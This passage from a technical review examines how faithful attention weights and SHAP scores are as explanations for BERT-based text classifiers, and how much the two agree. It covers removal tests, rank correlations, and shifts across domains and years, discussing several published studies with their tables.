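The weights in an attention layer sum to 1, so the layer computes an average rather than a sum. Leaving aside word positions and special tokens, it averages three identical vectors for "good good good" and produces the same output as for a single "good", whereas an additive model would triple the score. SHAP divides the credit for one "good" among the three copies, so each copy scores lower than the single word did and may rank below a neighbour it would otherwise outrank. Attention also splits its weight among the copies, but the two methods do not necessarily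 reduce their scores by the same factor relative to other words.

Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers are more critical in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, concluding that SHAP may not suit text at all. They trained classifiers to tell whether an article came from a reliable news source. One was a logistic regression, which has a fixed weight for each word or short phrase, so they could compare SHAP's ranking with the weights. The top 50 features in the two rankings overlapped by less than 40%. SHAP's top 50 left out nearly all the names of news outlets in the regression's top 50, and 20 of the 32 features that appeared only in SHAP's list consisted of function words such as "the" and "in".

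This comparison uses two different measures of importance. A regression weight describes a word's effect when it occurs, whereas Bašić and colleagues averaged the absolute SHAP values over all articles. For example, a rare outlet name might have a weight of 10 and occur in 1% of articles, while a common word has a weight of 1 and occurs in half of them. If each feature simply records whether the word is present, the average absolute SHAP values are about 0.2 and 0.5. SHAP ranks the common word higher because it affects more articles, so the difference in ranking does not mean that the SHAP values misrepresent the model.

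In a linear model, the same word can count towards "reliable" in one article and "unreliable" in another, though they also consider this impossible. A SHAP value for such a model is the weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so its sign changes when the word is rarer than average or absent.

Their observations about a fine-tuned DistilBERT are harder to dismiss, though they come from reading several dozen explanations and not from a systematic test. In one article, 10 of SHAP's 20 top-ranked features were punctuation marks. A high rank for punctuation therefore doesn't reliably show that the scores came from attention, and two methods that both rank commas highly could agree without either being faithful. In another article, "skating" counted towards "unreliable" in the headline and towards "reliable" in the first sentence. The model may have treated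 the two occurrences differently, or SHAP's masking may have caused the contrast.

### What could change with the domain

Most measurements of vector lengths, mixing and separators come from pretrained BERT and a few collections of English text, so any claim about how these causes respond to domain shift is an inference.

Text length is the clearest candidate explanation. Brunner and colleagues' proof implies that many different sets of attention weights can produce the same output for a 231-token review, but not for a 21-token tweet. Longer texts also contain more words with almost equal scores. On this reasoning, attention on reviews should be less faithful and agree less with SHAP. The BERT results in *ICE* are a reason for caution, however, because attention did better on IMDB reviews than on short sentences.

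Punctuation and separators could receive more or less attention in a new domain, depending on how people write there. Tweets, for example, may lack full stops and contain hashtags or strings of exclamation marks that attract attention instead. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) suggests that such patterns are not fixed, because [CLS] and [SEP] received very little attention when BERT processed source code, unlike with Wikipedia text.

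SHAP's ranking may also be more erratic in a transfer test, because the classifier may respond less predictably to masked text from a new domain. For a film-review classifier, a masked film review is unusual because of its masks, while a masked restaurant review also has an unfamiliar subject. Lower confidence could also make the signs of SHAP values more important, because a text classified with low confidence is likely to contain more words that count against the prediction.

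Attention weights have no sign and do not satisfy the Shapley properties in any domain, although the effect on the ranking may vary. How vector lengths and mixing can change between domains depends on the study design. In a transfer test, the model's parameters stay fixed, so only the new texts can change the lengths and mixing. Separate fine-tuning can also change the value matrices and earlier layers, so two copies of BERT might give a word the same attention weight but use it very differently.

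## Faithfulness and agreement when the domain stays the same

Showing that explanations get worse in a new domain requires knowing how good they were in the original one. In token-removal tests on text from the original domain, SHAP usually beats plain attention, and attention usually beats random token selection. SHAP and attention rankings correlate weakly even on this text, but so do the rankings from most other pairs of methods.

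### SHAP, attention and random tokens on four datasets

Eggen and colleagues compared SHAP, attention and random scores using the same removal test. They used three public BERT classifiers, one each for Stanford Sentiment Treebank sentences, IMDb reviews and AG News articles, and explained each model's predictions on text from its own domain. They also tested Treebank sentences of at most 15 tokens separately, because these are short enough to compute exact Shapley values.

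Their three metrics all replace tokens with the mask token. The first is an F1 score for how well predictions from only the top-ranked 20% of tokens match the original predictions. The other two are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over removal lengths of 0%, 10%, 20% and 50%. As printed, the formulas divide the sum of these four terms by five, and the first term is always zero, so comprehensiveness could not exceed 0.60. The scores are therefore not comparable with those from ERASER.

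The attention-based Shapley variants differ in the payoff they assign to a set of tokens. One just reproduces the attention from [CLS], averaged over all layers and heads. The "mutual" variant adds up the attention among the tokens in the set. Both also have a scaled form. The table gives comprehensiveness with 95% bootstrap intervals, which estimate how much the average would vary with a different sample of texts.

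| Method | Treebank, up to 15 tokens | Treebank | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.074 ± 0.016 | 0.070 ± 0.008 | 0.039 ± 0.001 | 0.020 ± 0.002 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.132 ± 0.022 | 0.134 ± 0.011 | 0.133 ± 0.002 | 0.087 ± 0.003 |
| Mutual attention | 0.102 ± 0.019 | 0.098 ± 0.009 | 0.106 ± 0.002 | 0.051 ± 0.003 |
| Scaled attention from [CLS] | 0.209 ± 0.025 | 0.227 ± 0.013 | 0.236 ± 0.002 | 0.144 ± 0.004 |
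| Scaled mutual attention | 0.176 ± 0.021 | 0.166 ± 0.011 | 0.125 ± 0.002 | 0.102 ± 0.003 |
| SHAP | 0.216 ± 0.023 | 0.219 ± 0.012 | 0.178 ± 0.002 | 0.163 ± 0.004 |

The other two metrics mostly give the same order. Each cell below shows the F1 score, then sufficiency (lower is better). The intervals for sufficiency are at most ±0.024.

| Method | Treebank, up to 15 tokens | Treebank | IMDb | AG News |
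|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.627 / 0.267 | 0.630 / 0.279 | 0.570 / 0.302 | 0.746 / 0.296 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.791 / 0.210 | 0.735 / 0.221 | 0.752 / 0.237 | 0.897 / 0.208 |
| Scaled attention from [CLS] | 0.873 / 0.137 | 0.845 / 0.153 | 0.812 / 0.208 | 0.928 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.886 / 0.138 | 0.873 / 0.149 | 0.859 / 0.179 | 0.936 / 0.160 |

Plain attention beat random tokens on every dataset and metric, and SHAP beat plain attention. The intervals for comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not overlap in any of these comparisons, but they do not cover variation between training runs because there was only one model per dataset.

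How much faithfulness appears to vary between datasets depends on whether explanations are compared with the random baseline by ratio or by difference. SHAP's ratio to random is 2.9 on the short sentences, 3.1 on the full Treebank, 4.6 on IMDb and 8.2 on AG News, but the difference hardly changes, at 0.142, 0.149, 0.139 and 0.143. The ratio rises because the random baseline falls. A news article's topic is usually clear from almost any part of it, so removing random words does little damage. For plain attention, the ratio also rises, from 1.8 to 4.4, while the difference is largest on IMDb, at 0.094. Comparisons between domains should report both figures, since a change in the ratio may come from the baseline rather than the explanations.

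Scaled attention did surprisingly well, given that it takes far less compute than SHAP. Its comprehensiveness matched SHAP's on both sets of Treebank sentences, was lower on AG News and was clearly higher on IMDb, though SHAP still did better on the other two metrics on IMDb. One possible reason the IMDb metrics disagree is that Eggen and colleagues ranked tokens by absolute score. SHAP's top tokens can then include strong evidence against the prediction, and removing those tokens raises the model's confidence. Scaled attention gives such tokens low scores because it sets negative gradients to zero.

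Removal tests may favour SHAP because both use masked texts, but this can't fully explain the gap between SHAP and plain attention. Scaled attention doesn't use masked texts, yet it scores as well as SHAP on short sentences. An obvious candidate for the other cause is that plain attention doesn't use the gradient.

Sampling can be a serious problem on long texts. A third attention-based payoff counts only the stronger of the two attention weights between each pair of tokens. Its Shapley values have no shortcut formula, so Eggen and colleagues estimated them from 100 sets of tokens per text. On IMDb, the scaled version had an F1 score of 0.569 when they drew the sets at random, no better than random tokens, and 0.804 when they drew them with KernelSHAP's weights. SHAP has the same difficulty on reviews, but on the short sentences, where they could check it against exact Shapley values, the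 comprehensiveness scores were almost identical (0.216 and 0.215).

Eggen and colleagues defend attention by pointing out that removal metrics measure only the effect on the output, whereas attention weights also encode relations between tokens. They know of no widely accepted metric for how well an explanation reflects what happens inside a model. This is a fair defence of using attention to study a model's internal workings, but not of using it to identify which words led to a prediction.

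### Misogynous tweets, example by example

There is less evidence for hateful tweets. In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT models to recognise misogyny in English and Italian tweets, with F1 scores of 68.8 and 79.8. They compared gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion (SOC), which hides a word while varying the words around it. To judge faithfulness, they erased one token at a time and checked whether the tokens with high attribution scores were the ones that changed the prediction.

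The English model wrongly classified "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. In the table, a positive score means the token counts towards "misogynous", except under the gradient method, which gave only positive scores.

| Token | Change in probability when erased (percentage points) | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SHAP | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.1 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
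| are | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | 0.0 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | −47.6 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

SHAP and SOC both identify "woman" as the cause of the error. The gradient method ranks it barely above "smart", and integrated gradients give it the wrong sign. Other examples gave similar results, and Attanasio and colleagues recommend SHAP and SOC for explaining misogyny classifiers.

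Some of their examples are less favourable to SHAP than this recommendation suggests. One Italian text opens with a two-word expletive that literally insults a woman but is used as a general exclamation. The model gave the text a probability of only 0.03 of being misogynous. Erasing the first word of the expletive raised this by 94.7 percentage points, and erasing the second raised it by 79.7. SHAP gave the first word a score of −0.69 but the second only −0.01. The second word has opposite effects with and without the first, and these nearly cancel out, as with "bad" in "not bad film". Attanasio and colleagues count this explanation as faithful, although it assigns almost nothing to a word whose removal reverses the prediction.

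The study reports no random baseline and no average removal score, so its evidence consists of a few worked examples. These show that SHAP can find the word that caused an error, but not how often it does so. Single-token erasure also favors SHAP and SOC, because both methods work by hiding words.

Attanasio and colleagues did not run the erasure test on attention. They inspected attention maps for single heads and found that the patterns varied too much to interpret. For "You are a smart woman", one head in layer 3 concentrated on "a", another head in the same layer did not, and in layer 10 a pattern appeared around "smart" and "woman". Brunner and colleagues' effective attention usually looked the same as ordinary attention, as expected for texts as short as tweets.

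Attanasio and colleagues conclude from these maps that attention is neither a plausible nor a faithful explanation. Variation between heads is a good reason not to explain a prediction with one head chosen by eye. But it is weak evidence about whether an average over heads is faithful. Such an average did better than chance on all four sets of texts in the tests by Eggen and colleagues.

### Measuring agreement

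Removal tests score each method separately. Agreement between methods is a different quantity, and researchers usually measure it with a rank correlation. For each of *n* tokens, let *d* be the difference between its ranks under the two methods. If there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

Kendall's correlation compares tokens in pairs. A pair is concordant if both methods put its two tokens in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders:

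τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / [ n(n − 1) / 2 ]

Both rank correlations range from −1 to 1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret. Without ties, τ = 0.20 means that the methods order 60% of pairs the same way and 40% the opposite way.

For "not bad film", SHAP's ranks are 1, 2 and 3 and attention's are 3, 2 and 1. The differences are −2, 0 and 2, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 48/24 = −1. All three pairs are discordant, so Kendall's is also −1. This is the lowest possible value for both, but one in six random orderings of three tokens would produce it.

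Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest-ranked tokens that two methods have in common. It ignores the order of the remaining tokens, which readers of an explanation seldom look at. In the example, SHAP and attention share no token at *k* = 1 and one of two at *k* = 2. Two random rankings of *n* tokens share a fraction *k*/*n* of their top *k* on average, so the expected overlap in the example is 0.67 at *k* = 2. For the top five tokens, the expected overlap is 24% in a 21-token tweet but only 2% in a 231-token review. Overlaps from texts of different lengths therefore need a correction for chance before they can be compared.

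The measured agreement between the same two explanations also depends on how we treat sign and ties. If we rank the tokens in the table for "You are a smart woman" from most positive to most negative, SHAP and SOC order nine of the ten pairs the same way. SOC has a tie between "a" and "smart", so the tenth pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and Kendall's correlation is 0.90. If we rank by absolute size instead, two pairs become discordant and the correlation falls to 0.50. Both methods still give "woman" by far the highest score, and the fall comes entirely from "You", "a" and "smart", whose scores are all close to zero.

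With the simple formula, ties prevent Kendall's correlation from reaching 1. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator and gives 0.95 and 0.53 for the same scores. Spearman's correlation usually gives tied tokens their average rank. If the software instead breaks ties by position in the text, it puts tokens that two methods both tie in the same order for each method and counts this as agreement. The Partition explainer is especially prone to this problem because it gives equal scores to tokens within an undivided group.

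Text length affects full-ranking correlations in two ways. First, the correlation between random rankings varies less in longer texts. The standard deviation of Kendall's correlation under chance is about 0.16 for 21 tokens and 0.04 for 231, so a correlation of 0.15 could easily arise by chance in a 21-token tweet but not in a 231-token review. Second, longer texts have more unimportant tokens, and disagreement about their order can hide agreement on the important ones. If two methods agree exactly on the three most important tokens and order the rest at random, their correlation averages 0.27 in the tweet and 0.03 in the review, even though a developer who reads only the top three tokens would see perfect agreement in both.

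### Low agreement on a transformer

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against attention as an explanation partly because it correlates weakly with other importance scores. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked whether those other scores agree with one another. They developed the argument further in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), but the correlations in both papers come from the same experiments, so they count as one piece of evidence.

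Neely and colleagues tested DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and has a single attention layer. The five datasets were the Treebank, IMDb reviews of up to 240 tokens, and three sets of sentence pairs. In MNLI and SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora, it judges whether two questions are duplicates. They trained each model with three random seeds and explained 500 test texts per seed. Attention scores came from attention rollout for DistilBERT and from the raw weights for the BiLSTM. The other methods were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP, but not masking-based SHAP.

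The table shows average Kendall correlations over all tokens for some of the pairs of methods.

| Model and pair of methods | Treebank | IMDb | MNLI | SNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT: attention, GradientSHAP | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| DistilBERT: attention, DeepLiftSHAP | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DistilBERT: attention, LIME | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
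| DistilBERT: LIME, GradientSHAP | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT: GradientSHAP, DeepLiftSHAP | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| BiLSTM: attention, GradientSHAP | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| BiLSTM: GradientSHAP, DeepLiftSHAP | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

On DistilBERT, attention had an average correlation of 0.166 with the other methods, which averaged only 0.109 with one another. These averages exclude pairs that share most of their algorithm, such as integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, which correlated at 0.39 to 0.55. On the BiLSTM, the other methods averaged 0.428 with one another but only 0.181 with attention. Judging methods by their agreement with others would therefore single out attention as the problem on the BiLSTM, but would count against nearly every method on DistilBERT.

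On DistilBERT, attention agreed more with four of the five other methods on IMDb than on the Treebank, although both datasets contain film reviews. With integrated gradients, for example, the correlation was 0.18 on IMDb and 0.05 on the Treebank. These figures do not support the expectation that methods agree less on longer texts. They also show that correlations can differ by about 0.1 between two datasets without a change in subject or task.

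Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using correlation to evaluate attention explanations. If established methods do not correlate with one another, it makes little sense to require attention to correlate with them. Low correlation can also hide a visible similarity. On one Treebank sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation was 0.01. Finally, they argue that testing by agreement assumes one ideal ranking, although several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, when two words together make one sentence contradict another, there may be no fact about which of them matters more.

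Jain and Wallace suggested that comparing only the top-*k* words would remove the noise from unimportant ones. Neely and colleagues answer that there is no systematic way to choose *k* across models and datasets, and they cite another study that found widespread disagreement with both fixed and variable *k*. Noise from unimportant words is also not enough to explain their lowest results. If two methods agreed only on the most important token of a 19-token sentence and ordered the rest at random, their correlation would average 0.11. GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP averaged 0.04 on Treebank sentences, which are about that long.

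The 2022 paper's advice is weaker than its criticism. It suggests checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly together with diagnostic metrics, but that check measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The earlier paper by Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests alone, which is better advice for assessing faithfulness.

### Integrated gradients and Partition SHAP on dementia transcripts

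*Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) used methods including masking-based SHAP to explain a BERT model that detects dementia from speech transcripts. The input ends with a sentence about the patient's diagnosis in which [MASK] replaces the diagnosis, and the model predicts the missing word. The model was trained on 105 transcripts of health interviews and 108 of people describing a picture of a kitchen. The 48 test transcripts were also picture descriptions, so the model had already trained on texts of that kind.

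Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde averaged each word's scores over all its occurrences. They took the ten words with the most positive averages under integrated gradients and the ten with the most negative, and compared these averages with the same words' averages under Partition SHAP. The Spearman correlation was 0.362, and the two methods agreed on the direction of 11 of the 20 words. For example, "reach" counted towards dementia under both methods, while "cookies" counted towards it under integrated gradients and against it under SHAP.

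Neither figure is clearly better than chance. Coin tosses would match on at least 11 of 20 directions about 41% of the time, and two random orderings of 20 words produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 12% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between training runs, because the integrated-gradients scores are averages over five seeds and the SHAP scores come from one. For "cookies", the integrated-gradients score averaged 0.113 with a standard deviation of 0.191 across seeds, so its sign could easily differ from one trained model to another. SHAP was also limited to 500 model evaluations per transcript.

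Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde say that partial agreement alone does not show that either explanation is unfaithful. Their deletion test on integrated gradients gives better evidence. Masking the 5% of tokens ranked as most favouring dementia lowered its predicted probability by only 0.008 on average, and masking the top 50% raised it by 0.032. The test has no random baseline, but masking tokens that support a prediction should not raise its probability. They did not run the test on SHAP, so we don't know whether the different words it selected were more faithful.

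### What low agreement proves

Low agreement is evidence of error when two methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity. GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP both approximate Shapley values, and Neely and colleagues used a padding token as the baseline for both. The correlation between the two methods was as low as 0.04 on DistilBERT, so at least one must be a poor approximation there, though the correlation doesn't show which. On the same dataset, the correlation was 0.81 for the BiLSTM, so how closely the two approximations agree can depend on the model.

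SHAP and attention measure different quantities, so they can diverge even when both are computed correctly. A low correlation between them therefore does not show that attention is unfaithful. Evidence of unfaithfulness has to come from removal tests or planted shortcuts.

Two methods can also do equally well in removal tests while choosing different words. SHAP and scaled attention had nearly the same comprehensiveness on the Treebank, but Eggen and colleagues print three Treebank sentences in which the two methods' top 20% of tokens have only two of three, one of two and one of three in common. For "rarely has so much money delivered so little entertainment", scaled attention chose "little" and "so", while SHAP chose "little" and "money". When several words in a text point to the same class, more than one short list of words can be a reasonable explanation.

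High agreement between SHAP and attention is also weak evidence that either is faithful, since the two methods may share a fault. If their correlation is lower on a new dataset, either method may have become less faithful, or the texts may contain more words that barely affect the prediction.

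## One trained model tested on new domains and later years

Two 2022 studies of BERT-base found no general decline in the faithfulness of explanations on unfamiliar text, although classifiers usually make more mistakes on such text. One study tested reviews from other domains, and the other tested texts from later years. In the first, removal scores mostly rose on unfamiliar reviews, but so did the scores of randomly chosen tokens.

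### Removal scores on unfamiliar reviews

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected faithfulness to fall along with accuracy. They used six datasets in two groups of three. The Treebank, IMDb and Yelp have two classes, while Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments have three (negative, neutral and positive). They tested each classifier on the other two datasets in its group, for a total of twelve transfers. The five explanation methods, which did not include SHAP, were attention, scaled attention, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the product of gradient and input.

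The tests measured normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Higher scores on both measures indicate more faithful explanations. Comprehensiveness was higher out of domain than in domain in 41 of the 60 combinations of transfer and method, and lower in 17. Taken at face value, this means explanations were usually more faithful on kinds of text the model had not trained on.

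However, the random baseline also rose in ten of the twelve transfers. The table gives comprehensiveness for the first group of datasets, with the average length of the test texts in brackets. The ratios are calculated here from the averages that Chrysostomou and Aletras report.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random | Attention | Scaled attention | Attention's ratio | Scaled attention's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
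| Treebank | Treebank (17 tokens) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 2.05 |
| Treebank | IMDb (247) | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 1.48 | 2.35 |
| Treebank | Yelp (153) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| IMDb | IMDb (247) | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.94 | 3.00 |
| IMDb | Treebank (17) | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 1.19 | 1.70 |
| IMDb | Yelp (153) | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.52 | 2.14 |
| Yelp | Yelp (153) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
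| Yelp | Treebank (17) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| Yelp | IMDb (247) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 1.53 | 1.79 |

When the IMDb classifier is applied to Treebank sentences, attention's comprehensiveness barely changes, from 0.31 to 0.32, while the random baseline rises from 0.16 to 0.27. Attention's ratio to the baseline therefore falls from 1.94 to 1.19. It loses most of its advantage over chance, although its raw scores alone suggest that faithfulness is stable.

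Some methods no longer beat random tokens. When the classifier trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, random tokens scored 0.27, against 0.22 for attention and 0.25 for DeepLIFT. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend using a method out of domain only if it beats random tokens, and treating a larger gap as a sign of greater faithfulness. Scaled attention was the only one of the five methods to beat random tokens on both metrics in every combination of datasets.

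### Why removing any token can hurt more

Chrysostomou and Aletras report the rise in the random baseline but do not test its causes. One possible cause is that a classifier recognises fewer cues in unfamiliar text, so losing any one of them affects the prediction more. Their examples of scaled attention illustrate this, though there are too few to test it. In the pantry review "Delicious and at a good price. would recommend.", the pantry classifier focused on "delicious", while the two classifiers trained on music-related reviews focused on general words such as "good" and "would recommend".

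Normalisation can also raise the scores, because it magnifies changes when the classifier is only slightly more confident on a text than on an empty input. Suppose its confidence is 0.98 on a familiar review, 0.80 on an unfamiliar one and 0.50 on an empty input. A fall of 0.06 then scores 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125 on the familiar review and 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20 on the unfamiliar one. For a single text, the scores for the explanation and the random tokens are divided by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change.

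However, clipping still affects the ratio. Chrysostomou and Aletras count any rise in confidence as zero, so rises and falls don't cancel out, just as they don't in an average of absolute changes. For this reason alone, a classifier that responds more erratically to masked text from a new domain gets a higher baseline. If clipping added 0.05 to both an explanation's score of 0.30 and a baseline of 0.15, the ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.75 even though the explanation was no worse.

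These changes can occur without a loss of accuracy. The IMDb classifier's F1 score was 91.1 on IMDb and 91.0 on Yelp, yet the random baseline rose from 0.16 to 0.21 and attention's ratio fell from 1.94 to 1.52.

Removing only part of each token might reduce the damage. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses metrics that zero out a share of each token's embedding based on the token's importance score. A token with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its embedding entries in the comprehensiveness test and keeps about 80% in the sufficiency test. Partly erased embeddings are no more natural than masks, though, so a random baseline is still necessary.

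### The ratios follow text length

Across the Treebank, IMDb and Yelp, the comprehensiveness ratios of both attention scores rise in every transfer to longer texts and fall in every transfer to shorter ones. The same pattern holds for sufficiency, and when the comparison with random uses the difference instead of the ratio. All three classifiers, including the one trained on the Treebank, have their highest comprehensiveness ratios on IMDb, then Yelp, then the Treebank.

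The printed scores have only two decimals, so the ratios could be off by about 0.1. Rounding could account for attention's fall from Yelp to the Treebank and scaled attention's rise from Yelp to IMDb, which are two of the twelve changes in comprehensiveness ratios. Chrysostomou and Aletras also don't report standard deviations for the removal scores.

The Amazon datasets offer a weaker check because their average lengths are closer: 24 tokens for pantry goods, 38 for digital music and 65 for instruments. Attention's ratio again changes in the expected direction in all six transfers. For example, the digital-music classifier's ratio rises from 1.08 to 1.21 when it is tested on instruments and falls to 1.05 on pantry goods. Scaled attention's ratio also changes as expected in five transfers and stays at 2.00 in the sixth. Several of these changes are tiny.

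A good token ranking might beat random removal by more on long reviews because they repeat their verdict. If one word decides the sentiment of a short sentence, removing a random 20% of the tokens will delete that word about one time in five. A long review may express its verdict in ten places. Random removal then deletes about two of them and leaves the prediction unchanged, while removing the tokens that a good explanation ranks highest can delete all ten.

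The ratios of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT fell in all six transfers among the Treebank, IMDb and Yelp, whether the new texts were longer or shorter, although repetition should help these methods too. In the transfer from the Treebank to IMDb, for instance, the ratio for integrated gradients fell from 1.37 to 1.22. Such declines would be expected if a new domain made explanations somewhat less faithful. But the evidence is weak, since neither method's ratio ever exceeded that of random tokens by more than 0.09, and DeepLIFT's ratio rose in four of six transfers on the Amazon reviews.

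Attention may have a particular problem with short texts. When the Treebank classifier was tested on Treebank sentences with the top 2% of tokens removed (one token in a typical sentence), attention scored 0.00 and random tokens 0.11. The token with the most attention had almost no effect on the prediction, perhaps because it was often a full stop or a comma. This explains only part of the problem, because with the top 20% removed, attention's ratio still follows text length in five of the six transfers and hardly changes in the other, from Yelp to the Treebank (1.33 to 1.35).

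Comparing different classifiers on the same texts keeps length constant. On IMDb reviews, attention had a ratio of 1.94 for the classifier trained on IMDb, 1.53 for the Yelp classifier and 1.48 for the Treebank classifier, so training on the same domain seems to help. On Yelp reviews, however, the Yelp classifier did worst, with 1.17 against 1.52 and 1.33 for the other two. The Yelp classifier has low ratios in every domain, and it was trained on 476,000 reviews, compared with 6,920 sentences for the Treebank classifier. Differences between classifiers therefore also confound this comparison.

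Each group has three datasets, so any other property that ranks them in the same order as text length could also explain the pattern. A cleaner transfer test would use new texts of the same length as the old ones, or cut both to the same length.

### Training a new classifier on the selected words

Chrysostomou and Aletras also tried FRESH, a test that does not involve damaged texts. An explanation method selects a few tokens from each text, and a second BERT classifier learns to predict the labels from those tokens alone. If the second classifier does well on a new domain, the selected tokens must contain useful information.

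The second classifier trained on the top 20% of tokens in each Treebank sentence and then received only the top 2% of each IMDb review, or about five tokens. Its F1 score was 81.8 when scaled attention selected the tokens, close to the ordinary classifier's 84.3 on full reviews. The score was 52.6 with plain attention, little better than guessing.

The removal test gives the same result when it uses the same length. Removing the top 2% of tokens gave a comprehensiveness of 0.39 for scaled attention, 0.14 for attention and 0.11 for random tokens. On IMDb, the ratio of attention to random was 1.27 at this length and 1.86 at 20%. Attention's good average on long reviews therefore comes mainly from longer lists of words, so it is little help to a developer who reads only the first five words.

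Over all datasets and methods, the two tests agreed less well. Chrysostomou and Aletras correlated FRESH accuracy with comprehensiveness and with sufficiency for each pair of training and test sets, and only 4 of the 36 correlations were statistically significant. They conclude that removal scores cannot predict FRESH accuracy. But each correlation covers only a handful of methods, so even a fairly strong relationship would often not be statistically significant.

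Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared how classifiers trained on different domains rank the tokens of the same texts. On Treebank sentences, the 20% of tokens ranked highest by attention overlapped by 57% between the Treebank and IMDb classifiers and by 46% between the Treebank and Yelp classifiers, compared with about 20% for random rankings. They suggest that the consistency of attention rankings could indicate how different two domains are.

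Integrated gradients overlapped more than attention (67% and 62%) but gave much worse FRESH results in domain, so consistency was not a sign of quality. The overlap may be higher because the method multiplies gradients by token embeddings, which both classifiers inherit from the same pretrained BERT. Its rankings could then agree even if the classifiers use different words.

### Later years instead of other domains

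Zhao and colleagues kept the task and the source of the texts the same and changed only the dates. For most of their six datasets, they drew the training set and one test set from the earliest 80% of the texts, then used the next 10% as a second test set and the latest 10% as a third. For FactCheck, a collection of true and false news stories, the training texts ran to May 2019 and the latest test texts dated from May 2020 to July 2021. Yelp and AG News had similar splits by year. The other three datasets were X-FACT, a collection of short factual claims, and two sets of Amazon reviews, one of digital music and one of pantry goods.

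They tested the same five methods plus LIME, GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP, and reported every score as a ratio to random. The table shows comprehensiveness ratios for five of the eight methods. In each cell, the first number comes from the training period and the second from the latest period.

| Dataset | F1 score | Scaled attention | Attention | LIME | DeepLiftSHAP | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
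| AG News | 89.1 → 85.5 | 2.95 → 3.08 | 2.18 → 2.51 | 1.22 → 1.38 | 1.01 → 1.02 | 1.03 → 1.02 |
| X-FACT | 38.2 → 38.2 | 1.64 → 1.58 | 1.02 → 0.92 | 1.05 → 1.01 | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.92 |
| FactCheck | 71.1 → 73.5 | 2.85 → 1.06 | 2.67 → 1.18 | 0.96 → 1.00 | 1.16 → 1.04 | 1.08 → 0.98 |
| Digital music | 69.3 → 58.2 | 2.71 → 2.52 | 1.93 → 1.63 | 1.08 → 1.05 | 0.92 → 0.75 | 1.19 → 1.18 |
| Pantry goods | 69.6 → 68.1 | 2.14 → 2.12 | 1.68 → 1.58 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.77 → 0.72 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
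| Yelp | 60.3 → 61.0 | 2.52 → 2.27 | 1.76 → 1.60 | 0.85 → 0.80 | 1.10 → 1.07 | 0.99 → 0.95 |

Scaled attention had the highest ratio of all eight methods on the latest texts of every dataset except FactCheck, where plain attention did slightly better. Both attention scores lost some of their advantage over time on five of the six datasets, but the losses were small except on FactCheck.

Changes in faithfulness did not match changes in accuracy. On digital music, the F1 score fell by 11 points, while scaled attention's faithfulness ratio fell only from 2.71 to 2.52. On FactCheck, the F1 score rose slightly, but scaled attention's ratio fell from 2.85 to 0.99 in the middle period and 1.06 in the latest. Zhao and colleagues write that scaled attention beats the random baseline by a large margin in all settings, but their FactCheck figures contradict this.

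The other methods that had clearly beaten random tokens on FactCheck also dropped to around 1.0 or below. This could mean that the explanations got worse, or that the model's predictions on the newer stories are so easily disrupted that removing any words does much the same damage. Telling which would require the raw scores as well as the ratios.

Zhao and colleagues also trained and tested classifiers on a random split of each full dataset, with no gap in time between training and test texts. For digital music, scaled attention had a sufficiency ratio of 3.19 on this split and 1.31 on the same-period test described above. Its comprehensiveness ratios were 1.61 and 2.71, respectively. Neither setting involves a shift, yet these differences are larger than most of the changes over time. Small changes in the table are therefore weak evidence that time affects faithfulness.

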